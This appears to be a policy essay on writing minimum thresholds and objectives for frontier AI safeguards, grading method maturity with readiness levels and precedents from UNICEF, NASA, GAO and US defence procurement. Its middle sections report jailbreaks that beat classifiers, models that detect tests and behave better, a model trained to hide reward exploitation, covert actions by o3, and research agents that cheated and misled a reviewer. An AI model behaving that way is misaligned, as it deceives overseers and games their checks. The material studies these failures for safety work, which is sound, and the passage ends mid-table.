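# Setting AI safety requirements when the methods to meet them are still immature

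## Two-level safety requirements and the problem of immature methods

A safety requirement specifies how safe a product or activity must be before anyone may go ahead with it. In many fields, the regulator, buyer or company that writes the requirement sets two levels. A product that falls below the lower level fails. The upper level is the target, and suppliers come as close to it as money and time allow. This works well where engineers have proven methods and know what each delivers, but less well where the methods are immature, meaning that nobody has yet shown they work under the conditions in which people will use them. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the methods are immature for several of the risks that most worry those who set the safety requirements.

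### Requirement, method and test

Engineers use "requirement" in a narrow sense. SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*, an entry in an online reference for systems engineers, describes it as an "agreed-to obligation" to perform some function or possess some quality, which engineers derive from somebody's need. A requirement does not specify how to meet the obligation, so the supplier needs a method, and someone needs a test to check whether the method worked. Any of the three can be missing while the others exist, as happened with kits for testing drinking water.

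UNICEF, the UN children's agency, helps governments check household water for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. The tests that suit field use take 18 to 24 hours, by which time the survey team has moved on, and the household does not hear the result. In 2016, according to UNICEF's *Rapid Water Quality Testing*, the agency published a target product profile, a list of specifications for a product that nobody yet sells. *Field-testing solutions for drinking water quality monitoring in low- and middle-income regions* (Pichel, Hymnô de Souza and colleagues, 2023) lists the profile's minimum requirements, which include a result within six hours, a price of at most 6 US dollars, false positives and false negatives each below 15%, and a kit that people without technical training can operate.

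The requirement came first, and the method lagged far behind. By January 2021 early prototypes had cut the time to ten hours. When Pichel and colleagues reviewed the kits on the market, seven years after the profile first appeared, they found that none met the profile. The kits still needed at least 18 hours of incubation, and most cost more than 6 dollars. The biggest obstacle was that they needed a source of power.

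Verification, which means showing by test, analysis or inspection that a product meets its requirement, was a separate problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a protocol in 2019 for verifying portable kits, and a Dutch laboratory used it on twenty of them, all of which worked by growing bacteria in a medium. Some newer designs work differently. WHO and UNICEF report that these cannot go through the same assessment, and that they are developing another protocol with AOAC International, a standards body for analytical methods. One prototype that UNICEF took to communities around Abuja in Nigeria in May 2022 gives its result within an hour. A manufacturer with a kit that fast may well have a method that meets the requirement but no accepted way to prove it.

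Sometimes the requirement itself is missing. The AI company Anthropic (2026) has explained that its first safety policy, written in 2023, left the safeguards for its more capable future models largely undefined because the company could not yet specify the right ones for systems several generations away.

### The terms

The water kit also shows why requirements need clear labels. Pichel and colleagues list six hours among the profile's *minimum* requirements, but UNICEF's own briefing describes a result in under six hours as the "ideal solution". A prototype that takes ten hours fails if six hours is the minimum requirement, but is respectable progress if six hours is the ideal. WHO avoided this confusion in its target profile for COVID-19 vaccines by using two columns, headed "Preferred" and "Critical or Minimal".

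Suppose that the setter of the water requirement does the same, and writes six hours in one column and one hour in the other (the second figure is invented). Six hours is then the minimum threshold, the lowest level of performance that passes. A kit that takes seven hours fails, even if it costs ten cents. One hour is the objective, the better level that the setter wants, and improvement beyond it earns no credit. A team that is in the village all morning would gain nothing from a result in forty minutes instead of sixty. A US Department of Defense glossary defines the objective in terms of money, as the point past which any gain in usefulness "does not warrant additional expenditure".

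The trade space is the range between the two figures, within which the buyer may trade performance against cost or time. A four-hour kit at 2 dollars may be a better purchase than a two-hour kit at 5 dollars, and the requirement allows the buyer to choose it.

Suppose one company has a five-hour kit ready to ship and another promises a one-hour kit in two years. Such promises tend to slip. Schedule risk is the chance that a promised level of performance arrives late, together with the harm the delay causes. Here, people go on drinking contaminated water because no kit has reached them, and a requirement setter who gives generous credit for the faster kit may cause more of this harm than intended.

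In AI, the setter wants to specify how well safeguards must perform. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, or security that prevents theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The water kit is similar. Although it doesn't clean the water, it lets a family know that its well is contaminated, so they can treat the water before drinking it.

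When AI companies and lawmakers speak of "thresholds", they usually mean capability thresholds rather than minimum thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once a model reaches it, triggers a duty to have stronger safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of a model that can support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish. Reaching a minimum threshold, by contrast, means that a safeguard has passed. "The model has crossed the threshold" could therefore mean that its safeguards are good enough or that it now needs stronger ones, so the full terms are needed to avoid confusion. A complete requirement often needs a capability threshold to set when the duty starts and a minimum threshold to set how well the safeguards must perform from then on.

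### Achievable or sufficient

The standard engineering advice is to set the minimum threshold at an achievable level. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for American procurement staff, lists technical feasibility and verifiability among the qualities of a good requirement. AcqNotes, an unofficial reference site on the same subject, defines the minimum as a value "considered achievable" with the money, time and technology available, at low to moderate risk. It describes anything below that value as not operationally effective or suitable.

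A minimum threshold has to be high enough for safety and low enough for available methods to meet, and a single figure may not satisfy both conditions. If available methods can reach the performance that safety needs, the setter can put the threshold anywhere between the level needed and the highest level those methods can reach. If the methods fall short, as immature methods do, no threshold satisfies both, and the setter has to choose which condition to give up.

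Developers can meet a minimum set at A, so they comply and the regulator records it, but the risk stays higher than it should be. If UNICEF had asked in 2016 for a result within 24 hours, kits already on the market would have met the time limit, and survey teams would still have left before the results came. A supplier who already passes also has little reason to work on anything better.

A minimum set at N reflects the actual need, but nobody may be able to meet it. That was acceptable for UNICEF because its profile was an invitation to manufacturers and banned nothing, so the slow kits stayed in use in the meantime. If every developer fails a binding rule, however, the people in charge will either halt the activity or ignore, waive or rewrite the rule. Anthropic has said that defining its higher safety levels so that compliance was easy would "undermine the intended spirit" of its policy,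 while the robust measures it had sketched earlier might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It rewrote the policy in February 2026, before its models reached those levels. The dilemma is real enough, though this is Anthropic's own account, and a company that sells models has an interest in finding strict requirements impractical.

The defence buyer can escape the problem more easily than the safety regulator. If no supplier can build a radar worth having, the buyer can keep the old one and spend the money elsewhere. But refusing to buy a safeguard leaves the danger in place unless somebody also holds back the AI system, which is a far more expensive decision and often someone else's to make.

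NASA partly solved this problem by spreading the two levels over time. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes how the agency treats spacecraft that carry crews. NASA accepts an initial minimum level of safety for the first flights and sets a stricter long-term goal. Until a programme reaches that goal, it must keep making safety improvements, although the agency's rules don't set a pace. A defence supplier, by contrast, may stop anywhere in the trade space. NASA allows the lower initial level because the first version of a spacecraft typically carries a risk that the agency would not tolerate for ever, and flying it exposes faults that engineers can then remove. Even after a programme reaches the goal, NASA wants its systems to be "as safe as reasonably practicable", so engineers should keep making improvements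 until the next one would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or technical performance. A target beyond which further improvement counts for nothing is a poor fit for safety, at least when improvement takes few resources.

Even the initial minimum is hard to check, because engineers can calculate the risk only from the accidents they have thought of. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia both involved interactions that the engineers had not properly appreciated. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore discuss reserving part of the tolerable risk as a margin for unforeseen causes. In an invented example, the tolerable risk of losing a crew is 1 in 100, and past programmes suggest that unforeseen causes will add 1 in 200. The risk that the engineers can calculate must then not exceed 1 in 200. The margin shrinks as flights accumulate and surprises become rarer.

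Much of this may not carry over to AI. Under NASA's approach, a small number of astronauts knowingly accept a higher risk in the early years, and engineers learn something from each flight. The worst misuse of an AI model would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and even a single case might be unacceptable. For lesser harms, which developers can observe and correct, a minimum safety requirement that rises on a schedule looks much more promising.

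### Why AI makes the choice harder

The bacteria in a village well change little from year to year, so UNICEF's six-hour figure will still be right when someone eventually meets it. With AI, the need changes because developers release more capable models while they are still building and testing safeguards for the previous ones. As a result, N can rise faster than A.

It is also hard to tell where N is. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, in part because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A setter who waits for solid evidence will therefore get it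 about an outdated model.

Methods are not much more settled outside the companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature and found no stable scientific consensus. Most existing standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI and address systems with narrow uses. The gap varies by risk, however, so the setter has to find out for each risk whether A falls short of N. Anthropic says that in May 2025 it put safeguards into operation against weapons-related misuse by people of modest means, at a reasonable cost. At the other extreme, a RAND report describes protecting model weights from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

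### The setter's decisions, in order

Writing such a requirement involves seven decisions. Each depends on the ones before it, though a bad answer to a later one can mean starting again from the first.

1. How mature is the best method on offer? Engineers often answer with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 (someone has observed the basic principle) to 9 (the method has proved itself in operation). Without some such judgement, A is a guess.
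2. What are the minimum threshold and the objective, in figures or in words that leave equally little room for argument?
3. Can anyone verify them? NASA advises engineers to identify a way of verifying each requirement while they are still writing it. Putting the word "test" next to a requirement is not enough: INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, warns that people often take the mere naming of a verification method as proof that verification is possible.
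4. What form should the obligation take? The setter can fix an outcome, prescribe a procedure, or ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
5. How much is performance above the minimum worth, if going after it may delay the safeguard?
6. When does the duty apply: on a date in the calendar, or when a model reaches a capability threshold?
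7. What happens if that moment comes and the safeguard is not ready? The setter can halt the activity, grant a waiver, impose a penalty or accept a weaker substitute for a time. It is best to settle this early, before a finished model is waiting for release and its developer is pressing for an exception.

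## Judging how mature a safety method is

Requirement setters who overrate a method's maturity will set a minimum threshold that nobody can meet in time, while those who underrate it will settle for less safety than developers could already deliver. Engineers who buy aircraft, satellites and nuclear waste plants have the same problem and handle it with a rating scale and a review procedure.

### The nine levels

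A NASA researcher devised the first readiness scale in 1974, with seven levels. The scale now in general use has nine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, lists the evidence for each level in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). The third column below gives the equivalent evidence for a hypothetical filter that blocks requests for help with making a weapon.

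| Level | What someone has shown | Evidence for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds | A paper reports that a small model can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones |
| 2 | The principle has a use | A proposal describes how to put such a model in front of a chatbot |
| 3 | The critical function works in an experiment | The filter sorts a few hundred sample questions correctly |
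| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | The filter, running alone, copes with a large and representative set of questions |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | The filter runs with a real chatbot against simulated attackers |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A near-final filter withstands skilled attackers at realistic volumes of traffic |
| 7 | A prototype works in real operating conditions | The filter handles some of the traffic from real users |
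| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final filter, on the final model, meets every requirement |
| 9 | The finished system works in actual use | Records from months of public service confirm the test results |

To move a method up the scale, its developers have to make both the version they test and the test conditions more realistic. A "relevant environment" reproduces the features of real use that could make the technology fail. For the filter, that means people trying to get round it, so a trial with a million customers would prove little if none of them tried. GAO also wants developers to explain how the test conditions differed from real ones, what went wrong, and what they plan to do about it. It advises buyers to wait for at least level 6, and preferably level 7, before they build a product around a technology.

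Assessors cannot rate a technology above the lowest maturity levels without knowing what it is for and where it will operate. They might rate the same filter 8 against curious teenagers and 4 against professional chemists.

### How assessors reach a rating

An assessment has five steps: plan it and pick a team, list the critical technologies, rate them, write the report, and act on it. For a major decision, GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the programme who are trained in this kind of assessment. Programme staff can watch and supply documents.

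The list of critical technologies is easy to get wrong. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its requirements and it is either new or used in a new way. The US Army missed some when it developed the Crusader artillery system, in part because it had long experience with them and took them for granted. The Navy left several technologies off its list for the Columbia class of submarines, so Congress may have had incomplete information about the risks as it committed more money. AI developers could easily make the Army's mistake. For example, a filter that worked on last year's model should be listed again when it is used on a new model, because the setting has changed.

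The team then rates each technology from test reports and other records. It interviews the people who ran the tests and checks that the conditions were acceptable. If the programme manager disagrees with a rating, the report gives the evidence for both views. A group of technologies gets the rating of its least mature member, so a safeguard that depends on a level 8 filter and a level 4 monitor is rated level 4.

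When a technology falls short, the buyer can pick a more mature alternative, change the requirement, or pay for further development. The maturity rating alone is a poor guide to that choice because it does not measure how hard the next level will be to reach. A method at level 6 could be a month or ten years from level 7. Some agencies therefore separately estimate the work, cost and time needed to reach the next level, and the chance that the work will fail. Anyone setting requirements who is worried about schedule risk needs that estimate as much as the rating.

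Ratings also go stale. Experts told GAO that they last between one and six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

### What happened to programmes that started early

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 weapons programmes worth more than $950 billion. Costs rose by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. A year earlier, GAO examined 52 programmes and found that research and development costs had grown by 34.9% and 4.8% respectively. The two samples probably overlap a good deal, so the earlier result adds less evidence than it might appear to.

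The figures on delay are more limited. The 2020 guide reprints four cases from a 1999 study. The Comanche helicopter began with five key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-tank munition with technologies at levels 2 and 3 cost 88% more and took 62% longer than planned. A Hughes satellite with a level 6 solar array and a Jaguar car with two level 8 features had no overruns. Four cases are too few to settle much, particularly when both successes are commercial products and both failures are weapons. GAO notes that the Comanche also suffered from changes to its scope and funding.

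The wider sample behind those cases has problems too. GAO's *Best Practices* covers 23 technologies from five defence programmes and six companies, and the auditors chose the companies because they were good at developing products quickly. The auditors also asked each technology's managers to rate how mature it had been when it entered product development. Managers who know that a project went badly may remember its technology as less ready than it seemed at the time.

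A related GAO comparison from 2020 has better figures on schedule, though it concerns prototypes rather than readiness levels. It found schedule growth of 13.3% in programmes that tested a complete, integrated prototype before their main design review, against 43.2% in those that did not. GAO rightly describes findings of this kind as correlations. Only 16% of the systems in the 2007 review, at most ten programmes, began development with fully mature technologies, and they may have been less ambitious or better managed than the rest. The direction of the effect is believable, but "32% against 3%" is not a sound basis for forecasting the delay of a particular safeguard.

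The Pentagon still starts programmes before their technologies are mature. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies, some below level 3. The scheme is for projects that can produce something usable within two to five years. When a deadline or budget depends on a rating, people find reasons to go ahead without a good rating, and AI companies are under at least as much pressure to do so.

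### Fitting the scale to machine learning

Several groups have tailored the scale to new fields. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) adapts it to spacecraft that make their own decisions, and summarises separate scales for algorithms, manufacturing and human factors, among others. The fullest version for machine learning is *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021), which adds a level 0 for pure theory and changes what the other levels require. At level 2 researchers work in simulations, at level 4 they must use real data, and at level 6 engineers rewrite the code to the standard of a product. Level 7 is integration with the surrounding software. At level 8 the system may run in "shadow mode", where it processes live data but nobody acts on its output. Level 9 covers deployment, after which the team has to watch for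 changes in the data that could degrade the system unnoticed.

Each technology has a card that records its maturity level, its assumptions and its known weak points. An example card, for a tool that helps pathologists examine brain tissue, records that the team would have to retrain the whole model to use images from a different source, and that nobody has validated the tool for other diseases. Whoever sets safety requirements could usefully demand a card like this for every AI safeguard.

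Lavin and colleagues also insist that any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or lower. This is sensible but awkward for frontier AI, where the main component is the model itself. If a safeguard takes four months to return to level 9, it might reach that level just as the next model arrives.

A more serious difficulty is that attackers adapt. Lavin and colleagues ask for tests with deliberately misleading inputs at level 6, but most of their concern is with data that drifts by accident. A factory camera that passes a thousand inspections will probably pass the next one because nobody is trying to fool it, whereas people who want to misuse a model study its safeguards. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of twelve published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost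 no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The earlier results may still have been accurate for the attacks that the defenders had thought to try.

A relevant environment is also hard to define for a system with so many uses. Ziosi and colleagues describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, since a frontier model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a very realistic trial may overstate how safe it is in use.

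### Grades for seven kinds of method

Readiness levels are still useful for AI if each one comes with a stated use and a date. The levels below are the author's judgement, based on evidence from 2025 and 2026, and an independent team could reasonably differ by a level or two.

| Method | Stated use | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Stop people of modest skill from getting weapons instructions | 8 |
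| Classifiers | Stop experts with time and automated tools | 5 |
| Alignment training | Reduce bad behaviour that existing tests can measure | 7 |
| Alignment training | Remove deception that a capable model conceals | 3 |
| Alignment audits | Find some bad behaviour before release | 6 |
| Interpretability | Explain why a model acted as it did | 4 |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Catch misbehaviour that a model does not try to hide | 6 |
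| Formal guarantees | Prove that a frontier model will not cause harm | 2 |
| Protection of weights | Keep out criminal groups | 8 |
| Protection of weights | Keep out the most capable states | 3 |

### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-documented safeguard of this kind. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the constitution to generate many sample requests and answers in a range of styles and languages. The developers then train one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the main model's answers. The second classifier reads each answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.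 If a new danger emerges, the developers edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype safeguard, meaning a single way of asking that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of the 183 participants found one that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and using 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, and four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

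In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper successor that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and had been through 1,700 hours of attacks. The next month, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack set off many alarms as it ran, so a company that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests has a chance of catching it. The two grades in the table are therefore more reasonable than a single one. Classifiers are a real obstacle for most people, and they already work in commercial products at a tolerable cost. But we lack good evidence about the few attackers skilled enough to do the most damage, including how often they succeed undetected.

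### Alignment training and the automated researchers

Alignment training is further training that aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Unlike a classifier, which sits outside the model, alignment training changes the model itself. It works fairly well on faults that developers can measure, and a study from August 2026 suggests that AI systems can now do much of the work of improving it.

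*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write it up, and try it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

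Each fault had three to five tests, and for each test the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

If the original model scores 0.4, the trained model 0.7 and a perfect model 1, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the tests, calculated by multiplying them together and taking the appropriate root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents gained nothing by improving on one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

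For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is useful evidence on whether a method still works on a different model, though even the larger models were far smaller than frontier ones. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, and a regulator who names a single benchmark in a requirement should expect the same result.

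Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers had one attempt and could not see results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

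In the part of the study closest to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training needed only about 2,400 examples. The 65% is weaker evidence than it looks because Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on that audit, whereas in the main experiments the audit was an independent check. Anthropic also supplied the models and employs or funds two of the three researchers.

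The results apply to faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that some faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time. If the findings hold up, people who set safety requirements can expect methods against well-understood faults to mature faster than they used to, though progress on concealed faults may not speed up at all. They should schedule reviews of the minimum threshold accordingly.

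*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model was also more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and this recognition made it behave better, so it was unclear how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

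### Audits, interpretability and monitoring

An alignment audit searches a finished model for bad behaviour or hidden aims. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether such audits work, using a model deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to keep quiet about this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A requirement for outside audits should therefore specify what the auditors may access.

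Audits have since become much cheaper. In Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used, one model plays the users and supplies fake results from software tools, while another scores the conversation. Audits get a fairly high grade because developers already use such tools before they release a model. But that grade is for finding faults, and a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has none. More trials with planted flaws would help, using models as capable as those on sale and flaws that resemble those that arise by accident.

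Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly, which would help them avoid being misled by a model that behaves well only in tests. They have had partial success. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which a model plans a rhyme or adds two numbers, but they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in the same month that sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's activity into recognisable concepts, were worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The simpler methods are more mature, but someone must first decide which pattern to look for. People setting safety requirements can ask for interpretability results as supporting evidence, but it's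 too early to base a minimum threshold on them.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A monitor that saw the reasoning caught 95% of a set of known cheats on programming tasks, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. Chen and colleagues used a similar monitor on their automated researchers and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods they report came from these attempts. The general weakness of monitoring is that a model's written reasoning may leave out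 what drives its behaviour, especially if the model has learned that somebody is reading. To raise the method's maturity grade, developers would need to measure how much a monitor misses when a capable model is trying to hide something, and repeat the measurement for every new model.

### Formal guarantees

Engineers can prove mathematically that certain small, critical programs do exactly what their specification requires. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will avoid those outcomes or keep their probability below a limit. A proof would give far stronger assurance than any number of tests, because it would also cover attacks nobody has thought of.

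All three parts look feasible for a narrow system, such as a controller for a power grid. But for a chatbot that gives chemistry advice to the public, nobody has a usable mathematical definition of harm or a model of what readers will do with an answer. No developer has published a proof of this kind for a frontier model. A regulator or other body that required one now would have no good basis for estimating when anyone could comply.

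### Protecting the weights

Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the company's classifiers or monitors, and can train away its good behaviour. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, worked out what it would take to prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

- SL1: an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days.
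- SL2: a capable professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks.
- SL3: a criminal group or an insider, on the scale of ten experts with $1 million and several months.
- SL4: a routine operation by a leading state agency, with about a hundred people, $10 million and a year.
- SL5: a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about a thousand people, $1 billion and several years.

These are good examples of requirements with a stated use, since each specifies the opponent and its resources. The measures for the lower levels are largely familiar from banks and defence contractors: keeping few copies of the weights, letting few people near them, watching those people, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. Protection against criminal groups gets an 8 because other industries have years of experience with such measures, though each company still has to show that its own version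 works.

RAND, by contrast, judged SL5 impossible for the time being, partly because some of the necessary technology did not exist in a form that an AI company could use. Its wish list included hardware that lets people use a model while physically preventing its weights from leaving, strict physical limits on how much data can flow out of a data centre, and completely isolated networks for research and training. RAND also thought that companies would need help from national security agencies. A company could lock the weights in a vault with no connection to anything, but then it could not sell access to the model or do much research on it.

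The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since begun to draft a standard for that level. The draft is useful even before anyone can comply, because hardware designers and data centre builders need to know years in advance what to aim for. But it does little to raise the readiness level. To reach readiness level 6, someone would have to build a prototype that runs a large model at a useful speed, then have a team with the skills of a major intelligence agency try to steal the model.

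## Writing the minimum threshold and the objective

Once setters know what the available methods can do, they have to turn a general wish, such as "AI agents should stay within their permissions", into a statement that a developer can pass or fail. A complete requirement has seven entries:

1. The attribute: the quality that matters, such as how far an aircraft can fly.
2. The measure: what the tester counts, in what units, and when the clock starts and stops.
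3. The conditions of use: where, at what scale and against which opponents the product has to perform.
4. The minimum threshold.
5. The objective.
6. The date from which the minimum applies.
7. The evidence that will count as proof.

The conditions attached to a requirement can matter as much as the two figures, though people argue most about the figures. The F-35A fighter had to have a combat radius (the distance it can fly to a target and still return from) of at least 590 nautical miles. In 2011 the programme's estimate was 584. The next year the Pentagon's requirements board changed the altitudes and speeds assumed in the calculation, and the estimate rose to about 610 with no change to the aircraft or the minimum. The new assumptions may have been fairer, but the case shows how easily a change in conditions can turn a fail into a pass. If a setter leaves the test conditions for an AI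 safeguard open, the developer can choose how skilled the attackers in the test will be.

### Why only a few attributes get a mandatory minimum

Until 2025, the US armed forces wrote requirements for major purchases under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). It classed a weapon's critical attributes as key performance parameters (KPPs) and those that were important but not critical as key system attributes (KSAs). Both had a minimum threshold and an objective, but missing the minimum for a KPP had much worse consequences. According to AcqNotes, doing so cancelled the requirement's official approval, cast doubt on whether the weapon was of any military use, and could lead to a review of the whole programme.

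The two kinds also differed in who could change them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for the Operation of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2015) notes that once the top boards had approved the document, they usually let the sponsoring service change anything in it except a KPP. Staff copied the KPPs word for word into the programme's official baseline, as the Defense Acquisition University explains, so nobody could quietly weaken them before they reached the contract.

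To choose the KPPs, staff listed what the system had to do, wrote at least one measurable attribute for each function, and then picked the attributes essential to the mission. AcqNotes advises keeping to about five, because programmes with more have less stable costs, schedules and performance. It also lists four that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) made mandatory (survivability, crew protection, energy and sustainment), which leaves room for about one more if those four count towards the limit.

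Each added minimum makes a programme less likely to meet them all on time. If each minimum independently has a 90% chance of being ready on time, a programme with five has a 59% chance of meeting them all on time (0.9⁵), and one with twenty has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). In practice the figures would differ, because one late component can hold up several attributes, so the chances are linked. Each extra minimum also leaves engineers less to trade for a better result elsewhere.

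Sometimes a setter writes the same figure for the minimum and the objective. This leaves no trade space, because the product either passes or fails and there is no benefit in exceeding the figure. Equal figures are right for attributes with no useful middle ground, such as whether a radio works with allies' radios or whether an AI agent can switch off the system that monitors it. If the attribute comes in degrees, equal figures often mean that nobody has worked out what more of it would be worth.

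The 2015 manual has three further rules that suit immature methods, one of which concerns the word "minimum". Before anyone had compared the options, the earliest document in a programme used to give "minimum values", which implied that anything lower was useless. The Joint Chiefs renamed them "initial objective values" to leave more room for analysis and trade-offs. An AI regulator with only a rough idea of what safety requires could likewise publish a provisional figure and wait before calling it a minimum.

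For software, the manual allowed programmes to replace the two figures with an "initial minimum value". A senior body closer to the programme then oversaw the detailed requirements, within yearly spending limits and with a review every two years. This arrangement makes sense for safeguards that developers update every few months, though the reviews would have to be much more frequent.

The third rule is riskier. After engineers finished the detailed design, the programme restated each threshold as the least that design was expected to deliver. The new figure is more realistic, but it reflects less of what the user needs and more of what the supplier has managed to build. If a regulator allows an AI developer to do this, the original figure should stay in the document next to the new one.

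### What replaced JCIDS

On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to "disestablish" JCIDS within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The details are in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a copy of the order dated 7 November.

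Several procedures replace JCIDS. Each service now sets its own requirements. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which used to approve them, now ranks the military's most pressing "Key Operational Problems" each year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board recommends funding for the top-ranked problems, partly from a reserve that begins with the 2027 budget. A new engineering office runs experiments on those problems with industry. A requirement counts as joint only if the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs a memo giving the legal reason. The Joint Staff then has 15 days to rule on it.

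The order also directs the services to give procurement staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. The services can still use minimum thresholds and objectives, but most of the central check on how they set and change them is gone. That is a defensible risk for weapons, because a service that accepts a worse radar has to fight with it. It would be a poor model for AI safety, because other people may suffer the harm when a developer trades away performance.

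### Britain's nuclear levels and objectives

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels for safety itself. Most of the nine numerical targets in its Safety Assessment Principles have a Basic Safety Level, which is the minimum, and a Basic Safety Objective. Four of the targets illustrate the range, with doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation exposure.

| What the target covers | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
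|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
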